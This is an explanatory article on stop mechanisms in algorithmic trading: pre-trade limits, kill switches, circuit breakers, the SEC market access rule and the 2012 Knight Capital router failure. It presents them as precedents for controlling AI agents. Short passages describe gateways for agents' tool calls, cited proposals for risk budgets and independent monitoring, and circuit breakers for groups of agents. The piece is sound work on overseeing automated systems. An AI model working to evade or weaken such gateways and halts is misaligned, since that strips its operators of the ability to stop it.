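# Kill switches and market-access controls in algorithmic trading as precedents for stopping AI agents

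## Where an automated order can be stopped

In algorithmic trading, software decides when, where and at what price to send orders to buy or sell securities, such as company shares. The software works in milliseconds or less, so a faulty program can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Regulators, exchanges and brokers (firms that trade on behalf of customers) have therefore placed automatic limits and halts along an order's path to the market. Some apply to a single order or firm, while others suspend trading for everyone. More recently, AI safety researchers have cited these mechanisms as possible models for controlling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.

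By 2010 a trading algorithm could place more than 1,000 orders a second. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) calculated that a malfunctioning algorithm that kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 could send 120,000 orders, worth $720 million, into the market if its owner took two minutes to notice. The example was hypothetical, but in May of that year US share prices had fallen by more than 5% within minutes before recovering. Some of today's stops are a direct response to that event, known as the Flash Crash.

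### From the customer to the broker's router

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 6,000 shares of a company at about $50 each, an order worth $300,000. The fund's manager enters the order into an order management system, which tracks the fund's holdings and cash and checks the order against internal rules and legal obligations. A second system then sends the order electronically to a broker. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes this as the usual route for large investors. A private investor's route is shorter, but it also runs through a broker. The SEC warned in *Trade Execution* (2013) that online investors often assume they have a direct connection to the market, but the broker receives the order and decides where to send it.

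The fund sends the broker a parent order, meaning the customer's whole order. The broker rarely sends it to the market in one piece. Large institutional orders would move the price too much if they arrived all at once, according to an SEC staff review of research on high-speed trading (2014), so an algorithm splits them into smaller child orders and feeds these into the market over time. A router, the program that chooses trading venues, sends out the child orders to fill the parent.

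The slicing multiplies the number of actions. Beason and Wahal studied 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to one large broker between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000 and took 84 minutes to work through, so the pension fund's order is typical. These parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or roughly 130 each. The algorithm sends child orders one after another or several at once, and prices the later ones according to what happened to the earlier ones. A human decides to place the parent order, and a trader with the right software can watch the child orders on a screen, but nobody approves them individually.

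### The broker's checks

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can refuse a child order before it leaves the broker for the market. It might refuse an order whose price is far from the current quote, which suggests a typing error or a software fault, or an order that would take the firm past a credit or capital limit. Credit and capital limits restrict the firm's exposure, which is what it could lose on its positions and outstanding orders. Outstanding orders count because another trader can turn them into purchases at any moment, even though they have cost the firm nothing so far.

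A pre-trade control needs a gateway, a point that every order must pass through and where a check can refuse it. Whether the broker's own system is such a point depends on how the broker shares its market access, the ability to send orders directly to an exchange or other trading venue. Under direct market access, customers enter their own orders, but these still pass through the broker's systems. Under sponsored access, orders bypass those systems and go straight to the venue under the broker's identification code. In 2010 some brokers offered sponsored access with no filter, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC pointed out that such a broker could be unaware of trading under its own code and have no way to control it, though it was legally responsible for every trade. The SEC's market access rule of that year ended the practice by requiring checks before an order is sent.

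### At the exchange

Once the child order reaches the exchange, it may trade immediately or have to wait. Under 0.4% of the child orders in Beason and Wahal's data were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Most were limit orders, which set the worst price the customer will accept, and nearly two thirds of those were priced so that they had to wait for another trader to accept them. An order waiting at the exchange, neither executed nor cancelled, is called a resting order. Some limit orders are cancelled automatically if they cannot trade at once, while others can stay for the rest of the day. A running algorithm will therefore often have orders at the exchange that the broker's own checks can no longer stop.

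A kill switch blocks new orders from a trader, a firm or a system and usually cancels its open orders as well. Brokers can build one into their own software, and exchanges offer them too. In the version Nasdaq described in 2020, the exchange adds up the value of a firm's trades during the day, along with its open orders if the firm wishes, and compares the total with a limit the firm has chosen. If the total exceeds the limit, the exchange closes the connections through which the firm sends orders and cancels its open orders. Nasdaq classes this as a post-trade process. Unlike a pre-trade control, which checks an order before it can take effect, this switch responds to a total that has already built up.

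Two further stops at the exchange apply to everyone who trades, whether or not their software is at fault. A price band prevents trades in a security outside a range around a recent reference price. For US shares, the reference is the average price over the preceding five minutes, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there, trading in that share pauses. This pause is one form of circuit breaker, a rule that suspends trading in a security or a market when prices move by a set amount. The market-wide version halts trading across the exchanges after a steep one-day fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The halt lasts for a period or, in an extreme case, until the next day.

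These rules determine whether the pension fund's child order can trade now and at what price, but they do not test whether the order was a mistake. A faulty program that buys steadily at ordinary prices, without moving them much, would trigger neither the band nor the market-wide halt.

### Clearing and settlement

If the child order finds a seller, the exchange sends the details to a clearing house, which in the US is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), a subsidiary of DTCC. According to DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, the clearing house confirms the details, then steps between the two sides and takes responsibility for completing the trade if either firm cannot meet its obligations. It also offsets each firm's purchases against its sales. Finally, a securities depository moves the shares between accounts while the firms' banks move the money. According to DTCC's *National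 Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC)*, the offsetting reduces the payments that members must exchange by an average of 98% a day, and settlement generally takes place one business day after the trade.

None of the four stops above can halt a bad order during the one-day interval. They act on orders, or on the conditions under which orders may trade, and by this stage the order has become a contract with another party. The clearing house's job is to make sure the contract is carried out. Even the failure of the firm that made the mistake would not release the other party from the trade.

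### Three meanings of "stopping"

"Stopping" an automated trader can mean at least three things: refusing its new actions, cancelling the ones it has already sent, or undoing their effects. These require different powers and work at different points on an order's path.

Refusing an order is simplest because the order has not yet entered the market. Cancelling requires the cooperation of the venue that holds the order, and another trader may accept the order before the cancellation arrives. Exchanges treat refusing and cancelling as separate functions. In a proposal printed in the Federal Register (2020), one US exchange let firms choose whether a breached limit would automatically notify the firm, block its new orders, or cancel its orders until it had permission to trade again. If a firm chose only to block new orders, its resting orders would stay in the market and could still trade.

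Undoing a completed trade is much harder than stopping an order. US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous", but the test is mainly whether it took place too far from a reference price, not whether one party's software malfunctioned. After the Flash Crash, exchanges gave up much of their discretion over which trades to cancel, because participants wanted to know in advance which would stand. Nasdaq limited cancellations further in a rule change that the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). During regular trading hours, trades inside the price band now stand except in a few listed situations, such as when the exchange calculated the band from a wrong reference price. Nasdaq argued that the bands could be considered the better protection because they prevent erroneous trades. Trades before and after regular hours,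 when no bands apply, remain open to review.

Someone who sold shares at a fair price may already have spent the money, and cancelling the sale would pass the cost of another firm's error to them.

### What a firm still holds after the stop

The pension fund's order for 6,000 shares at $50 shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose a fault in the broker's router prevents it from registering that the parent order is complete. It keeps sending child orders, all with a limit of $50, until it has tried to buy 45,000 shares. A kill switch then cancels the orders for 15,000 shares that are still resting at the exchange, but sellers have already accepted orders for the other 30,000. The fund takes the 6,000 shares it ordered, and the broker is left with 24,000, at a cost of $1.2 million.

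| Moment | Share price | Shares the broker holds | Shares in resting orders | Exposure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the kill switch acts | $50 | 24,000 | 15,000 | $1,950,000 | $0 |
| Just after | $50 | 24,000 | 0 | $1,200,000 | $0 |
| Later the same day | $48 | 24,000 | 0 | $1,152,000 | $48,000 |

Exposure in the table is the most the broker could still lose. For shares it has bought or offered to buy, that is their full value. The kill switch refused every new order and cancelled every resting one, which cut the broker's exposure by $750,000. Without it, the falling price would have filled the remaining orders at $50 and brought the loss to $78,000. But the broker still owns 24,000 shares, and it loses $24,000 for every dollar the price drops. It cannot use the clearly erroneous procedure to undo its purchases, because $50 was the market price.

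The broker has to sell the shares to get rid of them, and a sale is a new order. A switch that blocks all orders also blocks that sale, so someone must decide when to let the firm trade again. Selling in a hurry may also push the price down further. Halting a trader and closing its positions are therefore separate decisions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, makes the same distinction. It recommends that once many such systems trade the same share, a breached limit should halt the system instead of triggering a sale of its holdings. The sums in real cases can be far larger. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million on positions it held when its faulty orders stopped in August 2012, as the SEC found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

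### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by acting on outside systems. Each request it makes to an outside system, such as to make a payment, send an email or change a file, is a tool call. Typically the model reads the task and produces a request, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. One instruction from a person can lead to a long series of tool calls, much as one parent order leads to many child orders. A gateway for an agent is a point that every tool call must pass through, where a check can refuse it. Older trading algorithms also run without moment-to-moment supervision, but Goldstein (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank forum, says AI agents differ because they can make their own decisions. Agents also need not be limited to one kind of action. Perez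 (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes them as combinations of language models with tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users, and notes that an agent can sell off a portfolio or erase a file system.

Trading software is an attractive precedent for AI agents because it also acts on systems that its owner does not control, and does so faster than people can review. A broker does not own the exchange, just as a company whose agent sends a payment does not own the bank that receives it, and in both cases the action may be complete before a person has looked at it. Some papers borrow market controls directly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites the pre-trade limits and kill switches in financial regulation and recommends that AI trading agents work within explicit risk budgets, with independent monitoring of their tool calls. *Distributional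 AGI Safety* (2025) applies the circuit breaker to large groups of agents that deal with one another. It proposes first raising transaction costs or slowing access for the most active agents, then, if necessary, pausing all non-essential activity.

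## The market access rule: limits checked before an order is sent

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, has required US brokers to apply pre-trade limits since 2011. Some AI researchers now recommend such limits for agents. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010 and adopted it on November 3 of that year, with a few narrow changes after 47 comment letters. Brokers had until July 14, 2011 to comply, just over a year before Knight Capital's faulty orders reached the market.

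### Naked access

The rule mainly targeted naked access. Customers wanted to skip the broker's checks because these take time, and some trading strategies only work if the orders arrive first. Trading under a broker's code also helped customers keep their strategies confidential, and it let several firms combine their volumes to qualify for an exchange's lower fees.

Nobody knew exactly how common naked access was. The SEC cited a press report in which Aite Group, a research firm, estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading volume in US shares. Lime Brokerage gave a range of 10% to 38% in its comment letter. Some brokers had declined to offer naked access because of the risk, and the SEC feared that competition would eventually force them to offer it.

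Errors were reaching the market before the SEC adopted the rule. On September 30, 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm sent Google's share price down by as much as 93%, and many trades were cancelled as a result. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it went far over its credit limits. The SEC argued that such errors could happen under any kind of access, so it applied the rule to every order a broker sends to a trading venue, including orders for the broker's own account.

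US exchanges admit only registered brokers as members, so a duty on brokers covers every order that reaches an exchange. Alternative trading systems, private venues that match buyers and sellers, also admit subscribers that are not registered brokers. The original proposal would have let those subscribers send orders without any broker checking them, so the final rule made the broker that operates the venue responsible for the checks.

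### What a broker must do

A broker must limit the exposure it takes on from each customer and from its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed those limits. The rule's term for these limits is "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate". According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which are staff views and not rules, credit thresholds apply to customers and capital thresholds to the broker's own account.

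"Pre-set" means that the broker sets the limit before the orders arrive. "In the aggregate" means that the limit covers a customer's orders across all venues. A broker may divide the limit among venues, but it cannot move the unused part of one venue's share to another. In the SEC's example, a broker with a $1 million limit for a customer and access to five venues could allow $200,000 at each. A customer who used only one venue would then be limited to $200,000.

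The broker must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes, because their price or size is outside appropriate limits or because they look like duplicates. It can check orders one at a time or over a short period. Checking over a short period can catch a program that sends many small orders too quickly. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on total value would miss the error, but a comparison with the current share price would catch it.

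Other controls concern legal compliance. The broker's system must block orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade, and orders that break rules that apply at entry, such as those sent during a trading halt. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the systems that reach the market. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately after it happens. These reports come too late to prevent the trade, but they show the broker its actual exposure and help staff stop suspicious trading.

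All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to monitor them in real time, and only they may decide to adjust them. A broker can buy the software from an independent supplier, including an exchange, but not from the customer whose orders it will check. The broker must also investigate whether the software works, without relying on the supplier's assurances. Customers may add stricter limits of their own.

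The one exception is for a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better. The two firms can agree in writing that the customer will run certain compliance controls, such as monitoring for market manipulation. The broker that provides the access remains responsible for the result. According to the SEC staff, it can never hand over the financial controls, even to a broker in the same corporate group.

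The broker must review the controls regularly, and at least once a year its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The financial controls apply to orders that have not yet entered the market. No clause specifically requires a kill switch or the cancellation of resting orders.

### Testing an order

The rule leaves the choice of limits to the broker, so the figures in this example are invented. Take the pension fund again, which is buying shares at about $50. Its broker refuses three kinds of child order:

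- any order priced more than 5% away from the current quote
- any order for more than 1,000 shares
- any order identical to one sent within the previous tenth of a second

The fund also has a credit threshold of $1 million a day, which covers the shares it has bought and its outstanding orders. By mid-morning it has bought $500,000 of shares and has $200,000 in outstanding orders, so it has used $700,000 of the threshold. Five more orders then arrive.

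| Order to buy | Price check | Size check | Duplicate check | Total counted if sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 shares at $50 | Pass | Pass | Pass | $710,000 | Sent |
| The same order, a hundredth of a second later | Pass | Pass | Fail | $720,000 | Refused |
| 200 shares at $500 | Fail | Pass | Pass | $810,000 | Refused |
| 2,000 shares at $50 | Pass | Fail | Pass | $810,000 | Refused |
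| 200 shares at $50, in the afternoon | Pass | Pass | Pass | $1,005,000 | Refused |

Each refused order fails only one of the four tests, so a broker that left out any test would have let one of these orders through.

The afternoon order is the same as the first, but the fund has traded since then. It has bought shares for $600,000 and has $395,000 in outstanding orders. A broker that counted only completed purchases would see $600,000 and keep sending orders. If sellers then accepted all of them, the fund could go far past its limit before the broker's total included those purchases.

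Counting every outstanding order in full can also overstate the risk, because some strategies place many orders and expect few of them to trade. The SEC therefore lets a broker discount outstanding orders if it has a reasonable model of how many are likely to execute. If the model predicts that half of the fund's orders will execute, the broker could count the $395,000 as $197,500, and the afternoon order would pass. The broker must keep checking that the model is accurate. The discount is least reliable when prices fall sharply, because resting buy orders are then much more likely to execute.

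If the broker's router develops the fault described earlier, it keeps sending child orders after the fund has bought the 6,000 shares it wanted. Each order is for 200 shares at $50, so it passes the price and size checks, and it passes the duplicate check if the router waits more than a tenth of a second between orders. The credit threshold limits the damage even though none of these checks identifies the fault. If the fund has done no other trading that day, the threshold stops the router after orders for 20,000 shares, worth $1 million. The broker could still end up with 14,000 shares that the fund didn't order, at a cost of $700,000. Without the threshold, the router would have sent orders for 39,000 excess shares, worth $1.95 million.

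This only works if the broker puts the check after the router. A check on the fund's parent order, before the router divides it, would approve a single reasonable order for $300,000, because the surplus orders don't exist yet. The SEC's release accordingly describes controls that act on an order immediately before it goes to the venue.

### Why the check comes first, and why the broker runs it

Goldman Sachs suggested a looser system, in which a broker would count only completed trades, then block further orders and cancel open ones once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC rejected this because a fast program can build up exposure before a later check stops it. At the speed of the runaway algorithm in the SEC's example, $360 million of orders could go out between checks run once a minute. The SEC also expected that stopping errors early would leave fewer trades to cancel afterwards,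 making traders more confident that completed trades would stand.

The broker has to reject a forbidden order before it leaves, and the SEC staff later ruled out two ways of getting around this requirement. In the first, called "chase and cancel", the broker lets the order go to the exchange and immediately sends a cancellation. In the second, the broker scrambles the order so that the exchange cannot process it. The staff objected that an order might execute before its cancellation arrived, and that both methods could cause operational problems for the exchange.

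Commenters also disagreed about who should run the checks. Deutsche Bank, J.P. Morgan and other firms thought exchanges were better placed to catch erroneous orders. Some commenters added that checks at the exchange would treat every order there alike. The SEC agreed that such checks were useful and let brokers use them, but it kept the responsibility with the broker, which already answers for all trading under its code and bears the immediate financial risk. Leaving responsibility with the broker also has a practical advantage, because an exchange sees only the orders sent to it and cannot tell from those how close a customer is to a limit that covers several venues.

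The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that a customer's own risk software could be just as effective as a broker's. The SEC accepted that some customers had sophisticated systems, but objected that a customer who built or ran the required controls would in effect be "policing itself". That objection applies however good the software is, because a trading firm may know its strategy better than any broker does, but it gains from a looser limit, and the broker may have to pay if the trade goes wrong.

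### Delay, cost and duplication

Several commenters warned that the checks would slow trading. One said the delay would make some small firms' algorithms ineffective and end their business model. Others expected small brokers to leave the market, making shares harder to trade. The SEC accepted that the rule could slow orders, raise trading costs, reduce trading volume and lead some smaller brokers to merge, but it judged that the protection justified these effects. It also pointed out that no broker, large or small, could offer unfiltered access any longer. That removes the speed advantage of skipping the checks, but it does not help strategies that cannot work at the slower speed.

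The SEC expected the average broker to spend $51,000 on technology at the start to comply with the rule, and $47,300 a year after that. Most commenters who gave their own figures estimated between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers already had nearly everything they needed. As an illustration, it assumed that 5% of brokers would have to build a system from scratch, at about $270,000 each, and that the rest would only upgrade.

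The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers a total of $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year after that, including legal and compliance work. Knight Capital lost about four times that annual amount in a single failure in 2012. That loss does not show that the rule pays for itself, because Knight was already subject to the rule at the time.

Commenters also complained that several brokers often handle the same order, and that each might have to repeat the checks. The SEC answered that only the broker with market access has to apply them. It also exempted brokers from most of the rule when they forward orders to another venue on an exchange's behalf to get customers the better price shown there, because another broker has just checked those orders. The forwarding brokers must still block erroneous and duplicate orders, which their own systems could create.

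The chief executive's certificate was unpopular too. One commenter predicted that chief executives would have to hire consultants, at $500,000 to $1 million a year, because few chief executives understand risk software. The SEC had estimated that the certificate would take five hours of the chief executive's time each year, with compliance staff doing most of the work. It kept the requirement because it wanted the most senior manager to take responsibility for the controls. In five hours, a chief executive can question the people who run the controls but is unlikely to find a fault in the software.

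### Limits the broker sets for itself

The rule does not specify numbers for its limits. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to do what the rule requires, and what is reasonable depends on the business. For example, the SEC expected a check for duplicate orders to allow more repetition for a high-speed trader than for private investors. Some firms found this too vague. Deutsche Bank worried that a broker might break the rule by failing to set separate limits for particular sectors or securities. The SEC replied that a single standard would not suit every broker.

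The protection therefore depends on where the broker sets the threshold. If the pension fund's broker had set it at $100 million, the faulty router would never have triggered the control, even with the control working perfectly. The SEC staff leave the choice to the broker's reasonable business judgment, but say that the broker should be prepared to show how its figure "meaningfully limits" the possible loss. They also allow a broker to change a threshold after orders have reached it, if the circumstances justify the change and the broker records its reasons. This is useful when a customer has a legitimate reason to trade more than usual, but it also lets a broker raise the limit during an incident, when it may not yet know whether the orders are genuine.

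The threshold also leaves some risks out. The staff advise brokers to consider a customer's activity in all markets when setting it, but only securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems have to count towards it. The rule does not apply to ordinary futures contracts, so a customer could be well within the limit and still face large losses elsewhere.

These answers date from April 2014. The SEC's *Trading & Markets Frequently Asked Questions* (2017), an index of staff guidance last reviewed in September 2025, lists them and shows no later update.

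The rule and the release are good evidence of what brokers have had to do, but they offer only weak evidence that the controls work. The SEC estimated the costs down to the hours of individual employees, but it relied on past accidents and reasoning about the speed of trading to argue for the benefits. It did not estimate how many bad orders the checks would stop, and in 2010 it had no experience of the rule in operation. Evidence from practice had to come from firms whose software failed after the rule took effect. Mitchell, Nicolas and colleagues, lawyers at WilmerHale, list the settlement with Knight Capital among the SEC's first enforcement actions under the rule.

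## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: forty-five minutes without an automatic stop

Knight Capital, a Jersey City broker, accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On August 1, 2012, one of its routers sent out millions of orders that no customer had asked for. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop them, and the unwanted trades cost it more than $460 million. The market access rule had already applied for over a year. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were collecting, but no software enforced it.

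The fullest public account is the settlement that the SEC published in October 2013. Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings.

### How old code came back into use

On the day of the failure, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened its Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for trading private investors' orders. The SEC had approved the program on July 3, which left brokers about four weeks to prepare. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the NYSE issued three other changes to its trading rules on the same day. To take part in the program, Knight wrote new code for SMARS, its high-speed router.

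The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers, where an order could still activate it. The function originally had a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it in another application. That disabled the counter in Power Peg, but nobody noticed because nobody retested the function. The fault did no harm for seven years because Power Peg never ran.

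Knight's programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker sent with an order. A "yes" had switched on Power Peg in the old code, but in the new code it sent the order to the Retail Liquidity Program. This was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server that might receive a flagged order. SMARS ran on eight servers, and Knight installed the new code on a few at a time, starting on July 27. A technician missed one server, Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and no one noticed the mistake.

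On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which began sending child orders rapidly and, without its counter, did not stop when a parent order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS. This is the same fault as in the pension fund example, on a far larger scale.

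### What Knight bought and sold

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders, all small orders from private investors. From these Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of almost 1.9 million shares per parent order. Some summaries, such as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, give 4 million as the number of orders. The SEC used that figure for executed trades and gave the number of orders only as "millions".

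When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. The orders were large enough to move prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

*Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Collin-Dufresne, Bogousslavsky and Saglam, 2021) measures the effects of a glitch at an unnamed high-speed trading firm. Themis Trading, a broker, identified the firm as Knight when it discussed an early draft. Stocks in which the firm built up large holdings rose by about 4% during the glitch, and those it sold short fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal, while large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. These movements help explain Knight's loss, because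 the firm had pushed prices up while buying and down while selling, and so could expect worse prices when it reversed the trades. The final loss was about 7% of the value of the positions.

Very little of the damage could be undone. The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, The Trade reported. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that circuit breakers for individual stocks had halted trading in some and helped to limit the impact (CMS, 2012, *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue*). But a halt in one stock did not stop the router from trading in the others.

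Knight Capital Group (2012), the parent company, first estimated the loss at $440 million before tax, more than its revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter (The New York Times, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, 2012). The company survived on $400 million of emergency financing, completed the following week, and merged with the trading firm GETCO in July 2013.

### Warnings and checks on the orders

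The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. SMARS was processing other orders from the retail program, meant for pre-market trading, and these ran into the same installation error. An internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

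The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by including the emails in its routine monitoring. That may be true, but the important message is easier to pick out after the event. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the web engineer John Allspaw asked whether Knight's staff had received such messages before and whether they had reason to trust them. The SEC did not answer either question in its findings. The emails were also only warnings, so someone still had to read one, understand it and switch something off.

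Knight also had automatic checks for erroneous orders in the system where customers entered orders, the order management system and the system that matched customers' orders inside the firm. All three came before SMARS, so the checks applied only to the 212 parent orders, which were small and genuine.

Knight did have one control that extended to child orders. It capped the price of each parent order, and therefore of its child orders, at 9.5% away from the best quote when SMARS received the parent order. The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have had no effect until a share's price had moved by 9.5%. The SEC reported moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks, so most of the faulty orders would probably have passed.

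Knight had no check comparing the orders entering SMARS with the orders leaving it, and of the missing checks, this one fits the fault best. If a customer wants 500 shares, the check blocks any further child order once the shares bought and the shares in outstanding orders add up to 500. It needs no information about the market or about Power Peg. At Knight it would have blocked the first surplus order for each of the 212 parent orders. The SEC gave this comparison as an example of a control that Knight should have had. It also found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally.

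### The $2 million limit

Knight's systems put any trade that did not match the unfilled part of a parent order into a holding account called the 33 Account, so the surplus trades collected in one place from the start. Knight had given the account a gross position limit of $2 million, which applied to shares bought and shares sold short added together, rather than to the net difference between them.

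By that measure, Knight built up $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At an even pace, this is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have reached its limit in less than one second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could refuse orders, and SMARS kept sending them.

The actual pace was uneven. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that NYSE trading volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, and peaked at six times the average at 9:58. If Knight's positions grew slowly at first, the limit would have taken longer to trigger, but even at a hundredth of the average pace, the account would have reached $2 million in under a minute and a half.

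The delay matters because losses grow as positions build up. The table assumes that positions build up at an even pace and that the loss is about 7% of their value, as it was at Knight.

| Time until the orders stop | Positions built up | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

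The estimated early losses are probably too high, because Knight's orders would have moved prices less in a second than in 45 minutes. But even a person who noticed the problem and shut down the router within one minute would have let through about 60 times as many orders as an automatic limit that acted after one second.

An enforced limit would also have needed to count outstanding orders, which Knight left out of the position limits it set for some of its trading groups.

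Knight had the technical ability to build an automatic stop. The SEC noted in a footnote that one of the firm's trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. Knight had not applied the idea to its router or to the firm as a whole.

Even if the limit had been connected, a breach would not have shown which system was at fault, because the 33 Account held positions from several sources. Blocking only SMARS might have stopped the wrong system on another day, while blocking everything would have shut down a firm with a tenth of the market. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, raised a similar objection to kill switches run by the market, fearing they could stop all of a firm's trading when only one area had failed. IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* found this position odd for the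 head of a firm that might have lost much less with such a switch.

Joyce's concern is reasonable for a small error, but on August 1 Knight would have done better to stop everything. It is harder to judge how often a $2 million limit would have caused a false halt, a stop when nothing was wrong, because the SEC did not report the account's balance on ordinary days. If the balance regularly came close to $2 million, Knight would have needed a higher limit. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped trading within about 41 seconds at the average pace.

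### Staff without a procedure

Knight's main tool for watching risk was PMON, a screen that displayed positions after trades had taken place and could not stop an order. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. But PMON did not send automatic alerts or show the account's limit, so a viewer had to know the figure to recognise a breach. It also fell behind on busy days, and its reports on August 1 were inaccurate.

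The NYSE's chief executive said the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. So Knight's managers had a warning from outside the firm as well as the figures on their own screen, but the orders continued for more than half an hour.

Knight had no written procedure for an incident of this kind and left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. The SEC found that this made matters worse. Power Peg was still present on those servers and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

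The decision to return to the previous version was understandable. Engineers commonly do this when a system fails just after an update, and Allspaw pointed out in the Kitchen Soap post that it is unsurprising. It usually works because the previous version was working the day before. But Knight's old code was safe only as long as no order carried the reused flag.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been a safer first step, because it did not depend on finding the cause. The team could then have investigated without adding to the loss, except through any resting orders that Knight had not yet cancelled. The SEC said the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. That guidance has to be in place beforehand, because staff who have to weigh the consequences of stopping against a problem they don't yet understand may well try to fix it first.

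The SEC's findings do not explain how Knight finally stopped the orders. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an engineer's retelling, describes someone using a kill switch at 10:15. It is a weak source, and its figure of $7.65 billion for the positions is a billion dollars higher than the SEC's.

### Reviews that overlooked the router

Knight had reviewed its controls before the market access rule took effect, and the staff involved concluded that the controls complied. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop orders. Reviewers overlooked the same problems in later reviews. They also had to spend considerable time correcting the incomplete and partly wrong description of the controls they had been given to start from.

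Knight could have found the gap after an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce real price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added the test data to a checklist. These changes made the same accident less likely, but Knight did not ask whether another system could send bad orders for a different reason, or what would stop it.

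In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate the rule requires. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed the controls were compliant. Eight senior employees had given him similar assurances. Even with the right wording, the certificate would have been inaccurate, because Knight's controls did not comply.

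### What the settlement can prove

Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss. The SEC also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, limits and incident response plans. Besides the missing controls, the SEC found that Knight had broken short-selling rules, because its router sent short sales without marking them as such and the firm had not arranged to borrow the shares. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, although WilmerHale notes that two exchanges had already brought their own cases.

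Knight settled, so no judge tested the findings. They are probably reliable on what the software did, because Knight cooperated with the investigation and had itself published a similar loss figure. They are weaker on why people acted as they did, and don't explain, for example, why the technician believed all eight servers had the new code. Allspaw argued in the Kitchen Soap post that the SEC had only compared Knight's conduct with the rules, which is a regulator's job, and that engineers should not treat the result as an explanation of the accident. Allspaw also objected that phrases such as "reasonably designed" are easy to apply once everyone knows a design has failed.

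A reader who signed as "JC" replied under the post that, years before Knight failed, the SEC had called for a check at the point where orders leave for the market. JC is right. The SEC published that requirement in 2010, so the criticism of the unprotected router does not depend on hindsight, though the criticism of the unread emails and the missed server depends on it much more.

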